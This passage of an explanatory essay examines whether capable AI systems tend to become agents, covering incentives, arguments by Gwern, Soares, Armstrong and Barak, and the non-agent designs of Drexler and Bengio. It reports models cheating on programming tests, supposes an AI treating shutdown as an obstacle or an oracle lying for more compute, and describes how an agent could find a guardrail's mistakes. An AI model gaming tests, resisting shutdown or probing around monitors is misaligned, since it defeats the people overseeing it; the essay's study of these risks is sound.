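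In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's data, autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%. Compounded, these gains come to about 32%, slightly more than the 30% they report for all three generations of tools. The third generation, agents that work alone, therefore seems to have added very little to finished software. But these agents are the newest, and the study credits them mainly with the commits they wrote themselves, so it may understate their effect. On current evidence, agents are worth more than a pure tool, but most of the measured gain comes from agents working alongside a developer.

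This weakens the case for removing people, but not the case for building agents. An agent with a spending cap, or one that works beside a programmer, is still an agent because it chooses actions and observes their results. Developers can earn a great deal from such agents even if no one hands a whole job over to them.

### Military incentives

A similar argument applies to armed forces, for whom losing to a competitor means losing a war. Chan and colleagues suggest that militaries may expect more agentic systems to give them an advantage over enemies who have to wait for human decisions. If one country introduced such a system, others might feel forced to introduce their own before they could make them safe. The British government's 2022 defence AI strategy already described AI as an area of "geostrategic competition".

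Gwern thinks the pressure was visible earlier, in the American drone programme. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the pace of operations was reducing the pilots' oversight to a formality. He writes that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons whose decisions people would only audit afterwards.

The second premise is strongest in combat, where speed matters more than in most businesses. But commanders also have strong reasons to want control, since a weapon that misidentifies its target can kill friendly troops or widen a war. The argument also depends on what rival governments believe about autonomous weapons, because they could race to build them even if the weapons turned out to be a poor investment. Chan and colleagues think that a total ban would be difficult to introduce and maintain, and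 that it may be easier to stop the technology from spreading beyond a few advanced countries.

### Are agents a target?

The leading developers are trying to build agents. Desai and Riedl name OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that hope agents will take over many kinds of tasks that people do now. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is much more ambitious than the "research intern" it has already announced. Large companies were using more agentic systems before language models made the term fashionable. Google used reinforcement learning to control cooling in its data centres, and Amazon applied it to its supply chain.

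Companies build agents partly for commercial reasons. Desai and Riedl report that the industry presents agents as a way to get quicker returns on the billions it has invested in generative AI. A company that has made such an investment has a reason to pursue agents before they have proved profitable, and to exaggerate how soon they will be. An automated researcher is a different case, because OpenAI could benefit from it without selling it to anyone.

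Some of the motives for building agents aren't commercial. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. They also quote Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who called creating beings far more intelligent than people "a great and glorious goal". Researchers with such ambitions might keep building agents even if customers preferred tools.

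### Have agents paid?

Coding agents bring in real money for the companies that sell them. The twentyfold rise in spending per developer described above was for Claude Code alone, so it excludes whatever the customer paid for other AI products. But the figure comes from a single enthusiastic customer, and Anthropic has to pay for the computing out of that revenue. The total revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI is a poor guide to what agents earn, since it also includes chat subscriptions and other companies' use of the models. Desai and Riedl mention forecasts of a market worth more than $400 billion, which show what the industry hopes for. They also cite a report from April 2026 that only 2% of American households paid for a generative AI subscription.

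The evidence is weaker for the firms that buy agents. Desai and Riedl write that generative AI services haven't yet offered clear economic payoffs. According to one of their sources, it is hard to separate generative AI's effect on productivity from that of older AI software, so a firm that uses both may not know how much its agents have earned.

The software studies support the same conclusion. Agents have helped programmers write far more code and release somewhat more software, but nobody has shown that the additional software earns its makers more than it costs. Buyers may be paying for agents partly because they expect later models to be worth the money, much as the companies building them do.

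## The technical argument that capable systems become agents

The commercial argument would fail if customers preferred tools. Some researchers think developers would end up with agents anyway, either because agents learn better than tools or because training for capability produces agency as a side effect.

These arguments tend to conflate three outcomes. A system may be *able* to act as an agent, meaning that it does well when given a goal and tools. It may be *disposed* to act as one, pursuing goals nobody gave it or carrying on after someone tells it to stop. Or a developer may have *deployed* it as one. A language model in a chat window with no tools may be able to run an online shop, though nobody has deployed it to do so. A developer can also deploy a poor model as an agent by putting it in a harness, even if it can hardly act as one. If a user asks a model to summarise an email and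 the model also replies to the sender, that is a small sign of disposition.

### Choosing what to learn from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern's case for the greater intelligence of agents rests on the many decisions involved in learning and inference. He expects a system that makes those decisions well to beat one that follows a fixed procedure. He finds such decisions at several levels:

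- While working on an answer, a system can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how far to adjust its parameters after each one.
- It can ask for new data, such as labels for the pictures it finds hardest to classify.
- A program can search for a better network design instead of leaving the design to people.
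- A system can run experiments in the outside world.

The gains can be large, as they were in the search for the first faulty version of a program. Gwern cites a toy problem in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate *ε* grows in proportion to 1/*ε* if the examples are random, but only in proportion to log(1/*ε*) if the system picks them. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% takes 100 times as many random examples, but only twice as many chosen ones.

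His best-known case is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those records.

But most of the choices on Gwern's list don't make the finished system an agent. He counts attention, the mechanism that lets a network concentrate on parts of its input, as an action. Attention greatly improved machine translation, but a translation program that uses it still produces one translation and stops. A program that searches for network designs tries them and learns from the results, but the network it finds may only sort photographs.

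The case is stronger where a system can get useful data only by acting. Gwern points out that a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a robot has to try its best movement, learn from the result and try again. But training a system by having it act doesn't determine how people use it. AlphaGo learned by playing, and in the match against Lee Sedol it supplied moves for a person to carry out.

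### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except to communicate. It can therefore do anything a tool can, and the best choice from a larger set can't be worse than the best choice from a smaller one. The argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

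The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Developers have to find a good system on a limited budget, and a larger set of possibilities takes longer to search. A system that makes one choice among ten options has ten possibilities to consider, while one that makes ten such choices in a row has ten billion. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, may need more data overall and can take much more computing power to train. He expects them to perform better eventually, by a margin that grows with hardware and datasets, but this is a forecast and doesn't follow from the proof.

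The ideal agent also never acts when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent saves a company £5 per task compared with a tool, but once in 10,000 tasks it deletes records worth £100,000. The expected loss from deletions is £10 per task, so the company should use the tool, although a perfect agent would be better than either.

Even for ideal systems, the proof shows only what an agent is able to do, not what it is disposed to do. It also relies on the agent being able to hold back whenever acting doesn't help.

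### The cheapest recipe and accidental planners

Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect agentic planners even if customers don't want them. He puts less weight on either reason than on the usefulness of planning, and says he would be substantially reassured to learn that planners weren't uniquely useful.

One reason capable systems might become agents is how they are trained. Many tasks have little training data, so developers may want a system that can learn a new task from a few examples. The cheapest way to build one might be to train planners in simulated worlds full of other agents, then adapt them to particular jobs. A company that wanted translation software would then get a planner adapted to that task.

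Developers of language models have since worked in the opposite order, because pretraining alone was enough for a model to learn many tasks from a few examples. A weaker version of Carlsmith's suggestion still holds, because training one general model is presumably cheaper than training a separate one for every product. Anthropic, for example, uses Sonnet in both its chat product and its coding agent. So people who only want answers often use a model that its developer has also trained to act.

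Carlsmith's other reason is that planning could develop inside a system that developers train for something else. If planning helps to predict text, enough training in prediction might produce it, and the developers might be unable to tell. He quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with natural selection, which favoured reproduction and eventually produced people, who plan. (The theorems of Richens and colleagues don't support this route. They infer a world model from competent action, not the reverse.)

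Training a model to predict text seems to give it some ability to act. Gwern thought the idea of a planner hidden inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only on text, could imitate agents. A model can better predict what a fraudster will write next if it represents the fraudster's aims. But it can represent the aims of thousands of characters without having any of them itself, so skilful imitation is poor evidence of what the model is disposed to do. Bengio argues that developers can avoid accidental agency altogether.

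Carlsmith also warns that claims of the form "people do this by planning, so AI will have to" have a poor record. For instance, someone might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it wasn't clear that models like GPT-3 did any such planning when they wrote code.

### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 forum post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to say that it did, whatever was happening inside it.

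Soares argues that long tasks take place in a large world where obstacles keep disrupting plans. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to its target. He concludes that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for a system to succeed at long tasks without wanting things.

He also claims, while admitting he gives even less argument for it, that the target may not be the one developers trained for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and later invented birth control. An AI that had become very good at getting round obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another one.

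In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. A language model in a harness already tries another approach when its first one fails, so by Soares's definition it wants things. But its user can make it pursue something else by changing the prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on systems having wants that people can't easily change or test for, and being good at long tasks doesn't show that a system has them.

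A defender of Soares replied that one should first establish that capable systems want things, and then ask whether people can see and control what they want. That order is reasonable, but the first step proves much less than Soares's warning about shutdown requires, because it shows only what systems are able to do rather than what they are disposed to do.

Other critics asked why an oracle couldn't do long tasks by writing out instructions, such as those for building a fusion power plant. Soares had already answered a version of this, arguing that a complete plan has to cover every surprise and soon becomes too big to write. If a research project has 20 rounds of experiments with three possible results each, the plan needs about 3.5 billion branches. People would instead have to report each result to the oracle and ask for the next step, and he thinks calling such a system an oracle gives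 false reassurance.

One commenter accepted the arrangement and asked what was wrong with it. A person could train an AI for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work on how promising it looked. The AI might then aim only for a good rating in the next hour, not for the result six months away. It would still be an agent if a harness carried out its choices, but its own aims would be short-term. Training it this way could make it perform worse, since a rater may mark down a good step that looks odd. Nobody in the exchange knew how much worse it would perform.

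Chess programs show that persistence can be narrow. They look many moves ahead and overcome nearly anything an opponent does on the board. But as another commenter noted, if someone swaps the pieces or refuses to move them, the program does nothing about it. Soares counts chess as a limited case of wanting. How widely a system persists presumably depends on the obstacles it met in training, and a coding agent meets many more kinds than a chess program.

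### What would "tool-like" mean?

One critic asked Soares for predictions that could turn out wrong, and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it.

Another commenter replied that the whole dispute was about the word "tool-like", which the critic hadn't defined. The commenter added that defining it properly might take scientific advances, as defining the line between living and non-living matter did. The critic answered that Soares must have had some evidence for his judgment that existing models didn't want much, and that nobody can learn from the absence of wanting without being able to say what it would look like. The critic suggested asking a panel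 of researchers to rate systems on a scale.

A third participant proposed defining a tool as a system that has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and whose behaviour, when randomly sampled, is very unlikely to turn up a powerful optimiser that resists correction. He added that whether something is a tool depends on where one draws the system's boundary, since a calculator is a tool but a larger system that uses one may not be. Carlsmith has a similar example, in which separate programs propose plans for a company, predict the earnings from each plan, judge whether people would find it ethical, and assign the work. The combined system plans to raise earnings, although no single program has that goal.

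Christiano's objection suggests a more practical test. Researchers could give the same system two opposite goals in turn, put obstacles in its way, and then tell it to stop. If it pursues whichever goal they set and stops when asked, it can act as an agent but shows little sign of having aims of its own. If some aim persists across different instructions, that supports Soares's stronger claim. The test is limited because a system might behave differently when it can tell that researchers are testing it.

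The existing evidence fits the weaker claim better. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested whether simple measures of traits like persistence and adaptability predict success at harder work. One measure of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, the collection of real software faults. These results are preliminary. More capable models also tend to do better at everything, so a high correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the higher scores.

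*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Yudkowsky, goes further and says that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include models that cheated on programming tests although neither their users nor their developers wanted them to. This is evidence for Soares's second claim, because the models pursued a passing score instead of the working program people had asked for. But each model was still doing a version of its assigned task, so the cheating doesn't show an aim that carries over from one task to the next.

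### Advice to let the system act

Stuart Armstrong, who studied how to control oracles, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that even a pure tool might recommend being made an agent. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be faster and cleverer than anyone on the staff. For many goals, the best plan would then be to let the tool pursue the goal. The plan might do this less openly, for example by copying the software into another system or by having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

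Commenters objected that a tool with a finite instruction has no reason to do this. They argued that a program asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't give directions to Timbuktu, and that one that has to produce a plan and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that stopping afterwards doesn't limit what the plan contains. He granted that the difference between tools and agents is clear only at the extremes, and that finding out how far his toy case applies to real systems would take much more work.

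Armstrong's answer about stopping is right, but he overstates his conclusion by describing a tool "without a hint of agency" as motivated to become an agent. A program that ranks plans by their results may put delegation at the top without having any preference about whether anyone accepts. Someone who asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to process 10,000 invoices may well be told to connect an AI model to the accounts system, and that may be good advice. The user can refuse, or ask for plans that only people carry out. Armstrong has found a way for tools to lead to the *deployment* of agents, through people who take sound advice. The tool would deceive people only if it already had preferences about what happens next.

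### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the assumption that intelligence and agency have to grow together. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares intelligence with physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kg for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but with a forklift he could lift more than she does. He and the forklift have that strength together, but only he chooses where to drive it.

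Barak compares a pretrained language model to a forklift. It supplies intelligence, and its driver may be a person or another AI, including one that developers make by adapting the same model. He argues that because developers train the model to continue a sequence, and many problems take that form, it can keep getting better at solving problems without being an agent. He accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but he disagrees with Gwern that they will be more intelligent, since a person with a tool can draw on the same pretrained model as an agent.

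Barak's technical reason is that pretraining can use existing text, which lets a developer adjust a model trillions of times. Nobody could do that if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. In 2023 he estimated that pretraining took more than 99.9% of the computation that went into a model, with adaptation taking the rest. He made an exception for games such as Go, where self-play can generate better data than people have produced, but he didn't know what the equivalent would be for language in general.

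The 99.9% figure is probably out of date, because developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. It also measures a share of computation, not of ability. Barak himself noted that small, well-adapted models could compete fairly well with models that have ten times as many parameters. He regarded this as a difference in usefulness, not intelligence, but a developer choosing what to build may not care about the distinction.

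### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers have tested part of Barak's view by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. They usually measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The following invented results for two problems show how training can make a model look both better and worse.

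| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average for 1 attempt | Average for 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times as good on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in 2025. According to the summary of their results in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), standard training often raised first-attempt success without widening the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range. The likely cause is that training needs some successful attempts to reinforce, as described earlier.

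This supports Barak because it suggests that training mostly brings out abilities already present after pretraining. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that even habits such as checking an answer and backtracking from a dead end appear in models before reinforcement learning.

Other researchers think the training can also create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental support for the idea that models learn to combine steps they can already do into chains of reasoning they couldn't produce before. The curriculum paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve at the start. As of October 2026, researchers had not settled the question.

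Part of the disagreement may depend on how many attempts researchers allow. Suppose a problem takes ten steps to solve and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would usually fail a test that allows 256. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem on its first attempt about 60% of the time. Researchers could disagree about whether training gave the model a new ability or made an existing one reliable.

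Either way, the difference matters greatly for an agent, because an agent buying a ticket or changing a customer's records can't make 1,000 attempts and keep the best. It often has no answer key for identifying the best attempt either. Barak could therefore be right that most of a model's knowledge and skill comes from prediction, and reinforcement learning could still determine whether the model is useful as an agent.

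### From reasoning to acting

A developer who trains a model only to reason better, for example on mathematics, might also make it a better agent. There is some evidence of this in the time horizon METR measured, which rose tenfold between GPT-4 and o1, an early model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. But the two models differ in many other ways, so reasoning training may explain only part of the increase.

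Some skills probably transfer from mathematics to software repair, since both benefit from checking one's work and abandoning a failed approach. The transfer is probably incomplete, because a mathematics problem never returns an unexpected error message or changes while the model is working on it.

A cleaner test would train two copies of one pretrained model with the same amount of computation, one only on mathematics and the other on tasks that use tools, then run both in the same harness on unfamiliar work. If the mathematics copy did nearly as well, a developer who only wanted a better question-answerer would also be making a more capable agent, and would only have to decide whether to deploy it as one.

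## Designs that are not agents

A developer who wants a capable system that is not an agent can use a model without putting it in a harness. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have proposed more deliberate designs. Karnofsky's tool and Bostrom's oracle are defined mainly by what the system may output, but Drexler and Bengio also describe how developers would build it.

### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He suggested looking instead at what AI systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks.

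Sotala (2020) defines a service in Drexler's sense as an AI system that does a particular task, with limits on what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Developers make one by defining a set of possible solutions and an objective, then running an optimisation method. A superhuman translator would be a service even if translating well required detailed knowledge of engineering and history, because the limits don't apply to what the system knows.

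These limits allow agents in the sense used here. Sotala counts reinforcement-learning agents that work in separate episodes as services, and Drexler calls agents one class of product that provides services. A coding agent that repairs the shop's discount, reports back and stops would also qualify as a service. Drexler's proposal therefore includes agents, but not a single general agent that pursues long-term goals.

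A collection of limited services still has to cope with tasks nobody foresaw. Drexler's solution, which he outlined in slides called *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), is to automate the development of new services. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can take them over one at a time. Suppose a museum wants to transcribe 18th-century letters and no existing system can read the handwriting:

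1. A curator describes the job and sets a budget.
2. One service collects sample letters and labels them.
3. Another proposes several network designs and trains them.
4. A testing service measures their errors on letters that played no part in the training.
5. The curator accepts the best network, and the museum has a new service.

This development process can produce a system for almost any task, though no single system can do everything. It can also produce better labelling and testing services, which speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services". In his account, the range of available services provides the generality that a single system would provide in AGI.

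People would still set the aims of the research. Drexler distinguishes between taking part in research, guiding it and monitoring it, and he holds that people can guide and monitor it from outside the fast central loop of development. He also expects competition to give firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

OpenAI's researchers still choose most of what its agents work on, which so far fits Drexler's expectation. Developers now train one general model and use it in many products, which fits less well with his view that focused abilities were the best building blocks for broad ones.

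### Can a set of services act as an agent?

A combination of services might pursue a goal that no single service has, like the programs that jointly run Carlsmith's imaginary company.

Drexler answers that a system made of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, and that a system of many agents differs in structure from a single agent. A voting puzzle much older than AI illustrates the claim. Suppose three services rank three designs for a bicycle battery:

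| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Range | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

If the services decide by majority, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, even though each service's own preferences are consistent. No utility function could produce the group's choices, because A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A.

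This shows only that a combination *can* lack an overall goal. A firm couldn't use a system that went round in circles, so it would add a rule, such as picking the battery with the highest predicted profit. If a program then ordered the battery, measured the profit and chose again without human involvement, the combination would be an agent, whether or not its parts were agents. If a manager made each choice, the manager would supply the agency. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, and warned that advanced services could make dangerous AGI agents easier to develop.

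Even a service that only gives advice could steer people, depending on how its developers score it. If they reward a medical adviser whenever a patient recovers, it can raise its score by exaggerating the merits of a good drug, because more patients will then take the drug. If they reward it only for accurately predicting what would happen if a patient took the drug, exaggeration lowers its score. Drexler draws this distinction in general terms, though he accepts that competition may still favour systems whose messages people find appealing.

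### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his proposal, which he calls Scientist AI, on a similar distinction. He is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is developing it. Scientist AI's central component is a predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

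*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety. The design is meant to avoid "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Bengio and colleagues think current training can produce such behaviour in two ways. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model that developers reward for pleasing people may learn to steer them.

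Their first remedy is to change the form of the data the model receives. Software would label most text as a record of what someone said, with the source and date. It would reserve a separate "factual" form for direct measurements, proven statements, the outputs of programs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. An entry from the Flat Earth Society's website would become a record that the society made a claim in 2025. The predictor would have to assign a separate probability to the claim being true.

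A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might account for each record. When a record contains someone's claim, one of these hypotheses must be that the claim is true. The predictor therefore has to predict whether the claim is true, even on subjects where the data contains only opinions.

An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose 20% of compounds like a certain new one damage the liver, and its maker announces that it is safe. Makers announce this for 95% of the harmless compounds and 80% of the harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the compound is harmful becomes

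(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

The maker's announcement that the compound is safe barely changes the probability that it is harmful, because makers of harmful compounds usually say the same thing. If the compound then fails a test on liver cells that 90% of harmful compounds and 10% of harmless ones fail, that probability rises to about 65%. A model that only imitated makers' announcements would still call the compound safe.

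### The training objective

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with a prior and updating it on all the data by Bayes' rule, as in the liver example. The prior favours simpler explanations. Bengio and colleagues require a training penalty that is zero when every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for so many statements, so a real predictor would only approximate it.

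They also require what they call "consequence invariance", meaning that nothing in training rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Developers can't choose between two versions by seeing which one led to better results in use, but they can add later observations to the data for a future training run, as long as they treat them as ordinary records.

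In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers charity, Bengio said earlier researchers had assumed that developers would train an oracle by reinforcement learning to make good predictions. Such an oracle might lie now to get more computing power for later predictions, or try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. He said a predictor trained only to explain past data gains nothing from doing either.

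Some predictions change what they predict. If voters trust an AI's election forecast, announcing a 90% chance for one candidate might produce a 90% chance, and announcing 10% might produce 10%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. In Bengio's design, code outside the predictor chooses by written criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The choice still affects the election, but people can inspect the criteria behind it.

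The outside code also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If releasing the answer would raise the harm's probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7. The system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold that people have set.

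### What the safety theorem proves

Even with an honest target, training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a way that lets a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

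probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose a huge number of untrained predictors with random parameters are sorted into narrow bands by their training penalty. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training can multiply the share within a band by at most *C*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

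The proof is a few lines of algebra, because the theorem assumes that a finite *C* exists. The result depends on *C* and *R* being small, and the arguments for that are informal. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because they consider only harms that need many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors.

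They illustrate the size of *R* with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, and that 1% of predictors would make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the astronomical figure depends on it. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so a single flaw, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, *R* would be at least 1%. In their appendix, they acknowledge that the rarity can also collapse if harmful errors line up with the most common ways predictors differ.

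Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors within one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim.

The theorem also has a narrow scope. It measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the data doesn't reveal. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile queries, or interactions between several predictors. The safety case is more explicit than most, but it is conditional and concerns a system that nobody had yet built.

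### What LawZero has built

Bengio and colleagues report no trained predictor and no experiments. They specify what the data-labeling software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. In the April interview, Bengio said that a rough early version was still planned and would probably not meet all the mathematical conditions.

LawZero intends to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and to adapt existing models using the new objective. Adapting a model is cheaper, but the guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch. By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, which Bengio thought was enough to demonstrate the idea but not to train a model on the scale of the leading companies' models. It was negotiating with governments for much more.

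LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the theory paper, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper's case for accuracy assumes enough data and computing power, so it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would match an ordinary model given the same amount of each. Bengio believes a Scientist AI could be more capable than an ordinary model because it has to reason in explicit, checkable steps. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Wiblin also mentioned critics who fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

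If it works, the predictor could take over forecasting, estimating risks and assessing hypotheses. LawZero's first intended use is to monitor other companies' agents and block actions that are likely to cause harm. The predictor doesn't have to be an agent to do this, though this use depends on other companies having agents to monitor.

### Building an agent from the predictor

Bengio and colleagues state in their abstract that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agent. Bengio plans to do so himself. He told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized non-agentic AI in earlier presentations, when the world is demanding agents.

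Bengio starts by asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program could ask this about every available action, discard the risky ones, take the best one left, observe the result and repeat. This is very close to the "master program" that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio treats it as a feature of the design, provided the agent stays as honest as the predictor.

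An agent searching for effective actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail blocks 99.9% of harmful actions. It will almost certainly block a single harmful action, but an agent that searches through 10,000 harmful variations will find about ten that pass. Bengio therefore wants to train the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates harm as a single network, and to keep the agent away from actions where the harm estimate is uncertain. The network could learn how to act without reinforcement learning, from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

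Bengio expects the same kind of mathematics to cover this agent, but the published theorem applies only to the predictor. His full programme is an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, but only its first stage avoids agents altogether.

### Systems trained for immediate results

A more modest way to limit agency is to keep reinforcement learning but score each action only by its immediate result. Researchers call such systems myopic. A myopic coding assistant might receive a score for each edit immediately, with no credit for anything that happens afterwards. Training then does not reward it for accepting a worse result now to gain resources or influence later.

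But useful work often requires that kind of sacrifice. A chemist may spend a week checking whether a promising compound is toxic, which improves nothing that week but could save two years. A myopic system would skip the check unless a person who understood its value gave it a high score. The system's foresight would then be limited to that of the person scoring it, as in the earlier proposal to rate a six-month project hour by hour.

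A myopic system also needs less knowledge of the world. Richens and colleagues showed in their second theorem that choices made only for immediate results needn't reveal accurate probabilities. Myopia therefore suits tasks like sorting mail or ranking search results, but it is a poor basis for planning. Short-term training limits what a system aims for, but doesn't stop it from being an agent, because a harness can run a myopic model in a loop.

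### A drug-discovery programme without an agent

Finding a new drug is an agentic task, since the results of each experiment determine what to try next. Suppose a company wants a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. It has a predictor like Bengio's and a set of specialised services, but no system that acts by itself. The work might divide like this:

| Stage | What the AI could do | What people would do |
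|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to block | Estimate how likely each of 50 proteins is to drive the scarring | Pick one, considering cost, competitors and patients' needs |
| Find molecules | Predict how strongly a million molecules bind to the protein | Choose 100 to make |
| Make them | Propose a recipe for each | Run the reactions, or set up robots to run them, and deal with failures |
| Test them | Predict results and rank possible experiments | Choose and carry out the experiments |
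| Improve them | Revise the predictions and suggest changes | Decide whether to continue, change course or stop |
| Run trials in animals and people | Estimate doses and risks, and draft the plans | Get approval, recruit volunteers, treat them and watch for harm |
| Apply for a licence | Draft the application | Check it, sign it and answer the regulator |

Much of the intellectual work is in the middle column, including ranking the experiments. Bengio explained in the interview that a good predictor can be used to estimate an experiment's information gain, or how much its result would reduce uncertainty. Suppose the company has two equally likely explanations for why a molecule isn't working. Experiment A would give a positive result 90% of the time under one explanation and 10% under the other, while for experiment B the figures are 60% and 40%. Experiment A yields about 0.53 bits of information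 on average and experiment B about 0.03, where one bit would settle the question. The AI can report these estimates and leave the decision to a chemist.

Keeping the chemist slows the work only slightly, because making and testing molecules takes much longer than choosing them. If each round of making and testing takes 14 days and the team needs one more day to choose the next batch, the company completes about 24 rounds a year. An agent that chose instantly would allow 26.

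If a simulation takes one minute, however, and a person needs ten minutes to choose the next, the company can run only about 43 in an eight-hour day instead of 480. It could avoid most of this slowdown without an agent in the full sense. A chemist could approve simulations in batches, or a fixed formula such as Bayesian optimisation could pick each one from a list.

The company would miss an agent most when something unexpected happened. If a molecule won't dissolve, somebody has to notice, work out why, try another solvent and perhaps call the supplier. The AI can list likely causes, but a person has to describe the problem, try the suggestion and report back, perhaps repeatedly. Keeping up with new research raises a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues let outside code run searches for the predictor, as long as the searches serve the current question and their effects aren't used to train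 the predictor. If that code uses each result to choose the next search, it is running an agent's loop, even though the predictor isn't an agent.

### Which tasks lose most without an agent

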